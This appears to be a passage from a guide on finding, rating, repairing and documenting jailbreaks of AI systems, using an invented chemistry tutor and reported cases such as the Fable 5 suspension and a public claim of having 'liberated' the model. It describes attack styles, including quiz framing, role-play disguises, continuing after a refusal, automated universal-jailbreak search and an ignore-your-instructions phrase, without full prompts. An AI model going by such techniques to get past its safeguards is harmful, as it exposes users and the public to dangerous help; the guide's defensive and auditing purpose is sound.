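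Finally, a later change can undo a repair. Suppose the retrained classifier gives the forbidden answer a score of 0.84, just above the blocking threshold of 0.8. Teachers then complain about blocked homework, and the company raises the threshold to 0.9. The old phrasing now gets the answer through again, although the classifier hasn't changed. Changing the classifier itself can have the same effect. Averaging HaloGuard's corrected guard with the original to improve overall accuracy made it much worse at catching answers that turn harmful partway through.

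### From a report to a repair

A repair that avoids these problems takes nine steps:

1. Reproduce the weakness.
2. Rate its severity and decide whether users need temporary protection.
3. Find the layer that should have stopped it.
4. Generate variants of the attack and set some of them aside.
5. Retrain the classifier or add a rule.
6. Test the repair on the variants set aside and on harmless requests.
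7. Run it in shadow deployment.
8. Release it on every product.
9. Test it again after every later change.

A colleague should be able to reproduce the weakness from the red-teamer's report alone, so the report needs the full conversation, the product and settings, the model that wrote each answer, and the number of successful and failed attempts. The counts help rule out an accident, which could explain one success in one try but not 40 in 50.

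A rule that blocks the reported phrasing can go live within hours. An attacker can evade it by changing a few words, so the company should treat it as temporary protection for users while it prepares a proper repair. For a serious weakness, the company could also lower the threshold for intervening on that subject or switch off the affected feature until the repair is ready.

Lenin and colleagues assign each successful attack on their guards to the layer that should have caught it. An attack with a harmful prompt becomes training data for the guard that reads prompts, while one with an acceptable-looking prompt and a harmful answer becomes training data for the guard that reads answers. Some weaknesses need no training data. For example, the error that let red-teamers receive up to 128 extra tokens after a flag was in the surrounding software, so a better classifier would not have fixed it.

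**Generating variants.** *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the same team's report on its prompt guard, describes disguising harmful prompts in more than 60 ways, such as role-play or a claim of authority, and applying the same disguises to harmless prompts. Without the harmless examples, the guard could have learned to treat role-play itself as dangerous. A similar problem had occurred in an early version, when the team translated only the harmful prompts and the guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with almost complete confidence.

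If the attack on the tutor presents a forbidden request as a quiz, the company also needs plenty of harmless quizzes in its training data. Without them, the repair will probably block revision exercises.

**Keeping the test variants unseen.** Suppose the tutor company writes 20 versions of the attack and has a model produce ten close variations of each, for 200 in total. If it picked 60 of these at random for testing, nearly all of them would have close copies in the training data, and the test would overstate how well the repair works. The HaloGuard team avoids this by keeping each prompt in the same set as everything derived from it, including its translations and its harmless twin. The tutor company should likewise train on all the variations of 14 versions and test on those of the other six.

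**Checking harmless requests.** *HaloGuard 1.0* separates two kinds of false positive: permitted requests close to a forbidden subject, such as questions about chemical safety, and ordinary requests flagged because of an innocent word or odd formatting. A repair can increase either kind, so the company should test it on both, then use shadow deployment to check the result on its pupils' own questions. The weakness stays open during shadow deployment, so if it is severe, it makes more sense to release the repair at once and correct the false positives afterwards.

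### Two measures of a repair

How long a weakness stays open depends on the slowest product:

**time to protection = date of protection on the last product − date of the report**

A product counts as protected when it has the repair or no longer offers the affected feature. Suppose the red-teamer reported the phrasing on 10 March. The new classifier reaches the tutor's website on 10 June, its mobile app on 24 June and a version sold through a partner on 15 July. The website is protected after 92 days, but the time to protection is 127 days because it runs until the last product is protected. An average over the three products would be misleading, because an attacker can choose whichever is still unprotected.

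The other measure shows how much of the weakness is left:

**remaining success rate = successful unseen variants / unseen variants tried**

The table gives invented results for the tutor company's repair.

| Test | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks among 140 variants used in training | 105 (75%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Successful attacks among 60 unseen variants | 45 (75%) | 3 (5%) |
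| Flags on 100,000 harmless questions | 50 | 80 |

After the repair, 3 of the 60 variants still succeed, a rate of 5%. That is about seven times the rate in the first row, which would let the company truthfully announce that it blocks over 99% of these attacks. The 5% is a rough estimate. With only 60 variants, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 14%, and the range is wider still because the variants come from only six families. If pupils ask 10,000 questions a day, the repair also blocks about three more harmless ones.

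A company can easily look good by reporting only the time to protection or only the remaining success rate. A rule against an attack's exact phrasing could be in place in a day but leave the success rate near 75%. Thorough retraining might reduce the rate to 1% but take four months.

The unseen variants also make a good permanent test for later updates. But if the company trains on them, they are no longer unseen, and it has to write new ones.

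### Rating how severe a jailbreak is

Few companies can fix every weakness at once, so they need to decide which to fix first. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with industry partners, for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

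The level depends on four scores, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do the same with existing tools | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
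| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces expert-level attacks but needs an expert to write the prompts would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

If capability gain is zero, the rating stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, raters add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but never lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: one output is dangerous enough on its own, no repair is possible soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open weakness. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour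 across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a sample database attack that anyone can find in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The ban on lowering a level is useful because a developer has commercial reasons to call a jailbreak minor. But it protects less than it seems to, because the developer can still argue for low scores on the axes.

Log4Shell, a critical flaw in Log4j, became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free component that a huge number of programs use to keep logs. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find this flaw, and rates the jailbreak at different times.

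Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found Log4Shell in December 2021, so the capability gain is large. If the technique found only this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. But raters could then raise the level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would give an attacker no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. The model's output would be the same as before scanners could detect the vulnerability, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

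The company should therefore date each rating and review it when circumstances change. A rating can become too low as well as too high. If somebody publishes a secret technique, its discoverability score immediately goes from 0 to the maximum.

It makes sense to judge a jailbreak's severity by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, but the result then depends on other developers' safeguards. If a rival's model has weak safeguards, attackers can get the same help there, so jailbreaking a well-protected model gives them less additional capability. One developer's carelessness can therefore lower the measured severity of jailbreaks of other developers' models, even though the total help available to attackers has gone up.

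The Frontier Model Forum's scale of November 2026 uses the same kind of moving baseline. It scores four similar components from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Capability gain sets both a lower and an upper limit on the rest of the rating. This improves on simple addition, which can give a jailbreak a fairly high total for being public and easy to use, even if its capability gain is small. A score of zero means that ordinary platform rules and security ratings are enough to deal with a jailbreak, though the Forum warns that it does not mean the jailbreak is harmless.

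Neither scale has a separate score for how long a jailbreak keeps working. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes one. The score would distinguish a jailbreak that gets a single answer from one that lasts through a conversation or a long agent task. The score for the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 would have risen within days, when the institute's testers extended the jailbreak from single answers to agent tasks lasting many turns.

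The tutor company can't use either scale directly, since its main worry is chemistry, but it can ask the same questions. A phrasing that gets the tutor to give a nerve agent recipe would rank far above one that gets it to write a pupil's essay, even if pupils are already sharing the second one.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe a jailbreak was, and there was no common scale for rating it. The dispute took Anthropic's best public model offline for 19 days.

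| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| By 12 June | US officials learn that Amazon researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government allows a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
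| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government's order barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

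Officials had reason to worry about the jailbreak because Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Safeguards are the main thing keeping the public from using this ability. CNAS reports that the administration attributed the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access. CNAS also says that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, while Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon's report.

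At first, Anthropic called the problem "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had only verbal evidence. It later reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

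This is strong evidence that the researchers' results gave attackers little, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the technique could get Fable 5 to search harder targets, Fable 5 might find flaws that the other models would miss, and rerunning the reported cases on weaker models would not reveal this. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe a test on harder targets.

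**Outside criticism.** Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most and called the US response outsized, though Techzine admitted knowing very little about the specifics. It also criticised Anthropic for widening the safety margin to include clearly harmless uses and for trying to write rules for the whole industry. The last criticism matters because Anthropic had just argued that the jailbreak was minor because other models could do the same, and its draft scale then made that comparison decisive. Comparing against other models is sound, but a developer shouldn't be the only one to do it.

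CNAS blamed the lack of a process. It wants the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from different companies. Such testing would have answered the main question in June, which was whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere, and might have done so without taking the model offline for everyone.

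Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures from those tests.

The 99% figure is good evidence that people can no longer copy what the Amazon researchers did. It does not show how well the classifier handles unseen variants of the same idea, for which Anthropic has not published a success rate, or how well it handles unrelated jailbreaks. By the two measures above, the suspension protected users within three days of the launch, and the remaining success rate is unknown.

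The repair caused more false positives during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, programmers lost some of the model's usefulness for very little extra security. Anthropic may still have had no better option, since the model was offline and the government wanted the bypass closed.

### Handling claims from the public

Soon after the launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator separately claimed on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5 using several AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he published screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions.

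Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its main safeguards. The method got the model to continue after it had refused, which does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the answers came from another model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent use found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content.

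Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and a screenshot may not show which model answered. But SecurityWeek does not mention anyone outside the company checking the examples. The review of recent use is also limited evidence, since a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may leave nothing unusual in the logs. An independent tester with the full conversations and a record of which model gave each answer could have settled most of the dispute in a day.

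The published instructions matter less. Anthropic does not treat the disclosure of a model's instructions as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes its own.

Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies, to get better reports of possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would begin temporary measures immediately for the most severe cases. These steps are sensible, but they set no deadline for the finished repair, so a researcher who reports a medium-severity jailbreak can't tell whether to expect a fix in a week or in three months.

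### Repairing weaknesses faster

Most of the tutor company's delay came from waiting for the next scheduled retraining. Peng, Michael and colleagues showed in *Rapid Response* (2024) that a developer could start to defend against jailbreaks with a single example of each kind. They had a language model generate many similar attacks and fine-tuned an input classifier to block them. Attacks of the same kind then succeeded less often by a factor of more than 240, and less familiar ones by more than 15.

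For an attack that originally worked 60% of the time, those factors would leave success rates of about 0.25% and 4%. The 4% figure is the better guide to what happens after release, because attackers change their methods once the old ones stop working. The experiment is old, but the idea has lasted. A few months later, Sharma and colleagues made generated attacks part of the normal training of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers.

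The HaloGuard team retrains its guards every week. For four days, anyone can attack an AI agent protected by the guards. The team then spends three days selecting the successful attacks and retraining on them, and the next round begins against the updated guards. If the retraining works, it repairs a weakness three to seven days after someone submits the attack that exposed it, depending on the day of submission. An attack found just after submissions close must wait for the next round, so the repair takes about ten days.

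Speed makes it easier for bad data to get into the training set, so the team filters submissions. It removes near-copies and pays more for new kinds of attack. Language models grade harmful answers against a rubric. For attempts to steal secrets, the team plants known passwords and keys in the agent's system and accepts only submissions that match them exactly, because an attacker could fool a language model with a convincing fake. The team also pairs each successful attack on the answer guard with a safe answer to the same prompt, as in its earlier training on matched pairs.

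There is no evidence yet of how well the weekly repairs work over time. The team intends to publish a curve showing whether the guards become harder to break each week, but *HaloGuard 1.0* does not include one. The contest also accepts attacks only in English, so the repairs may do little for other languages. Any new release could undo an old repair, so a team that releases a guard every week needs to rerun all its earlier attacks each time, which an automated test can do overnight.

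| Method | Starting material | Time to a repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against the reported wording | One prompt | Hours | Small changes get past it |
| Rapid response | One example of each kind of attack | Probably days | Less familiar variants succeed more often |
| HaloGuard's weekly cycle | A week's successful attacks | 3 to 10 days | No published results over time |
| Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 | One report, with government and Amazon involved | Within about three weeks | More false positives in coding |

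The tutor company could combine the first two by blocking the March phrasing on the day of the report, generating variants of it the same week, and releasing a retrained classifier before the tutor goes on sale in April.

Attackers have become faster too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated method that improves an attack using only the system's responses. Two months later, its testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. An attacker with such a method can run it again on a repaired system. But the search begins with many refused requests, so a reviewer who watches for accounts with unusually many refusals might stop it before it succeeds.

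Blocking every published technique isn't enough either. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $14,200 and produced no universal jailbreak. Yet the article Gleave co-wrote reports that a universal jailbreak has got the same model to help with cyberattacks. After a repair, the tutor company should therefore pay a skilled tester to spend a few days looking for an attack on the new version that isn't on the list.

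## Recording what was tested

When the tutor company replaces its main model next year, it will have to try the March attack again. The red-teamer who found it may have left by then. If her only note is that "quiz phrasing gets through", a colleague whose attempt fails can't tell whether the repair still works or whether he has copied the attack badly.

### Who uses a test record

The engineer who repairs a weakness needs enough detail to reproduce it. The manager who approves the release needs to know which weaknesses are still open, how serious they are, and who will fix them and by when. The manager also needs to know how much effort the testers made, because finding nothing in two hours of testing means little.

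To check whether the company did what it claims, an outside auditor needs the raw logs of every test, including those that found nothing, and the date on which the company set each pass mark. The auditor couldn't tell from a summary alone whether the company had run a test five times and reported only the best result. The public can't see the logs, but a school considering buying the tutor should be able to check which version the company tested and against what sort of attacker.

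### One record, from finding to retest

The table shows an invented record of the March weakness, with a reason for each field.

| Field | Entry | Why the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | RT-2026-014, reported 10 March | It connects the report, the repair and later events |
| Versions | Main model 3.1, classifier 1.4, instructions 12 | A change to any of them can change the result |
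| Threshold | 0.8 for chemistry | The same classifier blocks less at 0.9 |
| Product and tools | Website, no tools, no fallback model | The mobile app may behave differently |
| Policy and target tasks | Chemical weapons rule, five forbidden questions | Readers can see which rule the answers broke |
| Tester | One staff red-teamer with a chemistry degree | A beginner might not have found it |
| Access and effort | A pupil's account, 9 hours, 350 attempts | Other attackers might need similar effort |
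| Success rule | The answer has at least half the details on a checklist | Nobody can redefine success afterwards |
| Grader error | A language model counted 41 successes, and a chemist rejected one | Automated graders make mistakes |
| Result | 40 of 50 attempts in this style (10, 10, 9, 8 and 3 out of 10 on the five questions) | "80%" could also mean 4 out of 5 |
| Severity | Moderate, because the answers left out steps a beginner would need | A later reviewer can challenge the reason |
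| Decision | Sell from April with the weakness open, approved by the head of product on 12 March | A named person accepted the risk |
| Owner and deadline | Head of the classifier team, all products by 30 June | Otherwise the repair may never happen |
| Retest | Classifier 1.5 on 8 June: 3 of 60 unseen variants succeeded (45 before), 80 flags on 100,000 harmless questions. Passed, with limits of 6 and 100 set on 12 March | The repair has to work without blocking much more homework |
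| Release | Website 10 June, app 24 June, partner's version 15 July | The weakness stays open until the last date |
| Not tested | Languages other than English, photographed homework, long conversations | Silence could look like a pass |

The release dates show that the partner's version got the repair 15 days after the deadline. The breakdown by question is useful to the engineer because the attack worked only three times in ten on one question, and finding out why might suggest a better repair.

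Grader error matters most when few attacks succeed. If the grader wrongly counted one safe answer in 20 as harmful, it would report about three successes in 60 answers even after a perfect repair, and the retest found three. The chemist should therefore read all 60 retest answers as well. Even if she confirms the count, the pass is weak, because the true success rate could be as high as 14%, and the limit of 6 in 60 was meant to keep it at or below 10%.

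**Using the identifier after release.** The company should put the identifier on everything it makes in response to the finding, including any temporary rule, the attack variants and the change notes for classifier 1.5. When the temporary rule fires on a pupil's question, the system can add the identifier to the log automatically. The classifier's score doesn't show which attack was detected, so a reviewer who finds a similar exchange has to add the identifier by hand. The company can then look for uses of the phrasing between April and July. The identifier should not describe the attack, because people who don't need to know the method will see it.

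### What "extensively red-teamed" leaves out

In April the company could have told schools that its tutor had been "extensively red-teamed, with no major issues". It could have defended that wording, because its tester had made 350 attempts and her colleagues had rated the unresolved weakness as moderate. But the schools would not have learned that one style of phrasing got forbidden answers four times out of five, that one person had done all the testing, or that she had not tried the app.

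An honest version is hardly longer: "In March, one of our staff attacked the website for nine hours and found one moderate weakness, which we will fix by 30 June." A school can then ask what the weakness is and whether to wait until July.

Large developers' published results can be just as uneven. In Fable 5's system card, Anthropic reports that the testing firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware past the safeguards and failed. Another firm, ALICE, failed to complete any of its tasks, but the card omits how long it spent. Readers can therefore judge roughly how much weight to give 10a Labs' failure, but not ALICE's.

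### Recording which model answered

A fallback can distort a test in either direction. Suppose a tester gives 200 tasks to Fable 5. The model handles 140 itself and solves 126 of them, and its classifiers block the other 60. Without a fallback, the score is 126 out of 200, or 63%. If Opus 4.8 takes over the blocked tasks and solves 30, the score rises to 78%. If the tester counts only the tasks Fable 5 handled itself, the score is 90%. All three figures are correct, but someone who sees only one can't tell whether it describes the model or the product.

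The UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, Inspect, records the information needed to distinguish refusals from genuine failures. According to UK AISI's guide *Fallbacks*, Inspect treats a refusal as an ordinary answer by default, so it typically scores zero and looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can make Inspect report each refusal as an error instead, but they should also set it to continue after errors, or the first refusal will stop the whole test.

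When a fallback model answers, Inspect logs which model the tester requested, which model answered and how many requests the fallback served. It also logs turns that went straight to the fallback because of an earlier refusal. Anthropic's API does not report the category of a refusal once another model has answered, so a tester who wants to know whether the cybersecurity or the biology classifier fired has to rerun the blocked tasks without a fallback.

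The record should also include the cloud platform, because Inspect's fallback setting works only on Anthropic's API. UK AISI explains that Inspect shows a warning and ignores the setting on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. In the example, the same command would give 78% on one platform and 63% on another.

Fable 5's cyber capabilities differ greatly with and without its safeguards. Its classifiers fired so consistently on cyber tests that it scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore published cyber results for Mythos 5, which is the same model with the safeguards off. In a Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Recording only Fable 5's score would accurately describe what users normally get, but it would leave out what an attacker could gain by getting past the classifiers.

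### System cards as public records

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's tests and safeguards, and it is the only test record most outsiders will see. The Fable 5 system card begins with a list of corrections that Anthropic made on 11 and 25 June 2026, within 16 days of the release.

Some corrections look trivial but change what a result means. On 11 June Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The wrong name implied that the safeguards were off when they were on. On 25 June it corrected its description of how it graded a test called BenchCAD. The card had described a new grading method, but the published scores came from runs graded without it.

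Another correction shows why the dates matter. The Fable 5 summary originally called the risk from misaligned behaviour "low", while the detailed section called it "very low". Anthropic changed the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In the later card for Fable 5.1, it rated this risk "low" because recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain. Someone who compared the original Fable 5 summary with the Fable 5.1 summary would find "low" in both and miss that Anthropic had become more worried.

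The list also mentions that Anthropic rewrote its description of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, but only summarises the change. The original paragraph is easy to find largely because critics such as Willison copied it. The tutor company should keep every version of its public record online so that nobody has to rely on critics for the old wording.

An accurate card can also become out of date. Anthropic warns that it updates its instructions and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, and calls some of Fable 5's results a snapshot from early June. Those results do not cover, for example, the classifier it added in July.

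### Which rules are binding

Recording most of these fields is good practice rather than a legal requirement. The table shows the main rules on test records as they stood in late 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it requires or recommends |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, with documentation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | A detailed report on each such model |
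| California's SB 53 | Binding | A published safety framework and transparency reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Similar reports, and annual outside audits from 2028 |

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable and widely used that they could do harm on a large scale. Their providers must test them adversarially and document the tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes in detail how to do this. The experts who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. Signing it does not prove that a provider complies with the Act, which applies whether or not the provider signs.

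Signatories promise to give the EU's AI Office a model report by the time they release a model, with a short extension in some cases. The report covers how they ran and scored each relevant test, what access and resources the testers had, and the limitations of the safeguards. Signatories must also justify the release in the report and list the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This list is unusually useful because the provider can use it to know when to reconsider. Each update needs a version number, a date and an account of what changed and why. Signatories also keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

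The Code also calls for at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These help a regulator understand the test and see how the provider graded it, but they are too few to reliably reveal rare failures. If 5% of a model's outputs were harmful, five samples would include a harmful one only 23% of the time. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one, and the Code allows it to request more than five.

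In the United States, California and Illinois regulate large developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Both states require these developers to adopt a safety framework, publish transparency reports and report serious incidents (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

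Illinois requires the transparency report to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer can include required information about a model in a system card. Developers can therefore use system cards, which began as voluntary documents, to meet a legal duty.

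Illinois is the first state to require large AI developers to have annual audits by an independent third party. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that California's law has no such requirement. No developer has to be audited yet. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large.

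The auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must get access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). According to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor assesses whether the developer follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. An audit should expose a company that promises tests and doesn't run them, but it is a weaker check on one that promises very little, because the developer writes the framework that the auditor uses.

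Other governments are considering similar audits. DLA Piper reports that a draft federal bill would have the US government license the organisations that audit large developers, and that Virginia has told officials to study the idea.

Probably none of these rules apply to the tutor company, because it is far too small and did not train the model it uses. A school can still ask for a test record in its contract, and could reasonably insist on the list of open weaknesses and the date of the last retest.

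### Publishing results without publishing attacks

A complete record contains a working attack. Publishing it would let other companies test their products and outsiders check the claimed result, but it would also give the method to people who couldn't have found it themselves. Even after the tutor is repaired, the same phrasing may work on a competitor's product, just as FAR.AI found that published techniques still worked on some models.

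Even a list of what was not tested can help an attacker. If the company announces that it has never tested long conversations, an attacker knows where to start. The company should still publish gaps that are easy to discover and matter to customers. For example, an attacker can find out in minutes whether the tutor works badly in Hindi, and a school in India needs to know. The company should withhold technical details, such as how much of a conversation its classifier reads.

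Tiered access is a sensible compromise. The company could publish the number of attempts and successes, the testers' hours and access, the severity of the flaw and the date of its repair. Schools that buy the tutor could also learn which subject was affected and whether their version has the repair. Auditors and regulators could read the attack itself on a secure system. Within the company, only the people who repair and retest the safeguard would have copies.

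The law already allows some information about AI systems to be kept from the public. Signatories to the EU Code give the AI Office a report with almost no redactions, and publish a summary only when needed to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove details from the summary that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Illinois exempts certain information related to its law from freedom-of-information requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). These exceptions are reasonable for attack prompts, but a company could also use commercial secrecy to hide an embarrassing result. It should at least mark each removal and give the reason.

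Outside testers also need some freedom to publish, because a developer that controls publication can delay bad news indefinitely. Under the European Commission's Code, a signatory can't delay publication of independent evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. Under the same rule, an outsider who reported the tutor's weakness on 10 March could have published in late April, when all three products were still vulnerable. The company would probably have asked for more time, but it would have had to explain why the repair would take until July.

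The main drawback of tiered access is that the public has to trust whoever sees the full record. The company can reduce this problem by publishing a hash of the record, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone later edits the file, its hash will no longer match the published one, so an auditor can check that the record hasn't changed since the hash was published. A matching hash doesn't show that the record was accurate, so the auditor still needs the raw logs.

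## Recording what the safeguards did in use

The tutor company's test record shows only how well the repaired classifier did in tests. To find out whether anyone has tried the March attack since June, or how many harmless questions the repair has blocked, the company also needs an intervention log, with an entry for every time a safeguard blocks, rewrites, falls back or escalates.

### One event, from flag to decision

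On a Thursday in September, a pupil writes a practice quiz about chemical weapons treaties and asks the tutor to check her answers. The classifier scores the tutor's draft just above the threshold, so the system blocks it. She clicks a button to ask for a review. The next morning, a reviewer reads the exchange and decides the block was a mistake. The table shows the invented log entry.

| Field | Entry | Why the company keeps it |
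|---|---|---|
| Event number and time | EV-58213, 17 September, 16:42 | Staff can find the event and put it in order with others |
| Product and account | Website, pupil code 7F3A | A code reveals repeated attempts without naming the pupil |
| Versions | Main model 3.1, classifier 1.5, instructions 12, policy 7 | Staff can compare flags before and after an update |
| Category, score and threshold | Chemical weapons, 0.83, 0.80 | A narrow result is more likely to be a mistake |
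| Action taken | Blocked, no text shown | The action can differ from the classifier's decision |
| Model that answered | None, fixed message sent | After a fallback, another model wrote the answer |
| Text | Prompt and draft stored separately under reference T-58213, no rewrite | Most people who use the log don't need to read the pupil's words |
| Notice | Block message with a review button, shown at 16:42 | The pupil needs to know that she can object |
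| Appeal | Requested at 16:44 | The company can check how long pupils wait |
| Reviewer and reason | Reviewer 4, 18 September, 09:15: treaty history, no method | A second reviewer can challenge the decision |
| Outcome | False positive, answer released | Engineers can use confirmed mistakes to improve the classifier |
| Related finding | RT-2026-014, added by the reviewer | It connects the event to the March attack, which also used a quiz |

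If the system had rewritten the draft, the protected store would hold both versions. When the reviewer records her reason, she should describe the exchange without quoting it, because any quotes from the pupil would stay in the log after the company had deleted the stored text.

A company that relies on the model developer's classifiers cannot fill in every field. Anthropic's responses include the category of a refusal, the model that answered and a list of every attempt, but no score or threshold. The company should leave those fields empty and store the request's identifier so that Anthropic can look up the request. It should also count refusals by category rather than by explanation, because Anthropic may change the wording of its explanations.

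### Decision traces

Zhou and colleagues built a similar record into their system for small language models. The system makes up to four decisions about each request: whether to admit it, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer it, and whether to release the response. For each decision, a "Decision Trace" records the rule or score behind it, the evidence consulted, the outcome and the time.

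The system's traces record passes as well as blocks, which helps when somebody later asks why a harmful answer went out. In the team's own test of 600 scenarios, the system handled 102 wrongly. The traces help locate the stage where each error first appeared, but the team did not test whether human auditors find them usable.

The record should include which rule fired. In one sample entry, the system blocked a request for bomb-making instructions because the request also contained a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions. The entry is therefore not evidence that the system would have blocked the request without that phrase.

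Another of their experiments shows why the log should record the action as well as the decision. The team let the input check record its rejections as usual but stopped the system from acting on them. The system then intercepted 54.0% of harmful requests, down from 81.5%. A log of the input check's decisions alone would have looked the same in both cases.

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, includes standard names for fields in AI system logs, such as the model requested and the model that generated the response. A company that uses these names can read logs from several suppliers with the same tools, but it would still need its own fields for appeals and related findings.

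### Checking repairs and updates

The company searches the log for the identifier RT-2026-014 to learn whether the March repair ever fired. Suppose it finds 38 entries between June and September, which reviewers judged to be 2 real attempts and 36 harmless quizzes. Reviewers add the identifier by hand, so it appears only on events they have read. If they read a random quarter of all flags, the best estimate is that the repair stopped about 8 real attempts and 144 harmless quizzes, which means it works but mostly blocks people who are studying.

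If the search had found nothing, it might have been because nobody tried the attack, or because the repair never reached the mobile app. The company can tell these apart by sending a known variant of the attack through each product every week from a marked test account. If the app's log has no entry for the test, the repair is missing or broken there.

The log can also help identify an update that raised false positives. Suppose chemistry flags on the website rise from 80 to 140 per 100,000 questions in one week of October. That week, the company changed the tutor's instructions on the website but not in the mobile app, and pupils started a unit on pesticides. If flags rose in the app too, the pesticide unit is the more likely cause. If they stayed near 80, the new instructions probably caused the increase. Reviewers should then read a sample of flags from before and after the change, because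 some of the extra flags could be real attacks.

This comparison requires the total number of questions for each product and version, which a log of interventions does not contain. Without the totals, the company could blame an update for a rise in interventions that happened only because users asked more questions that week.

The log should also include the policy version, because a change in the rules can look like an improvement in the classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of that model's fall in cybersecurity false positives to the company's new policy on vulnerability searches.

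### Estimating what the safeguards missed

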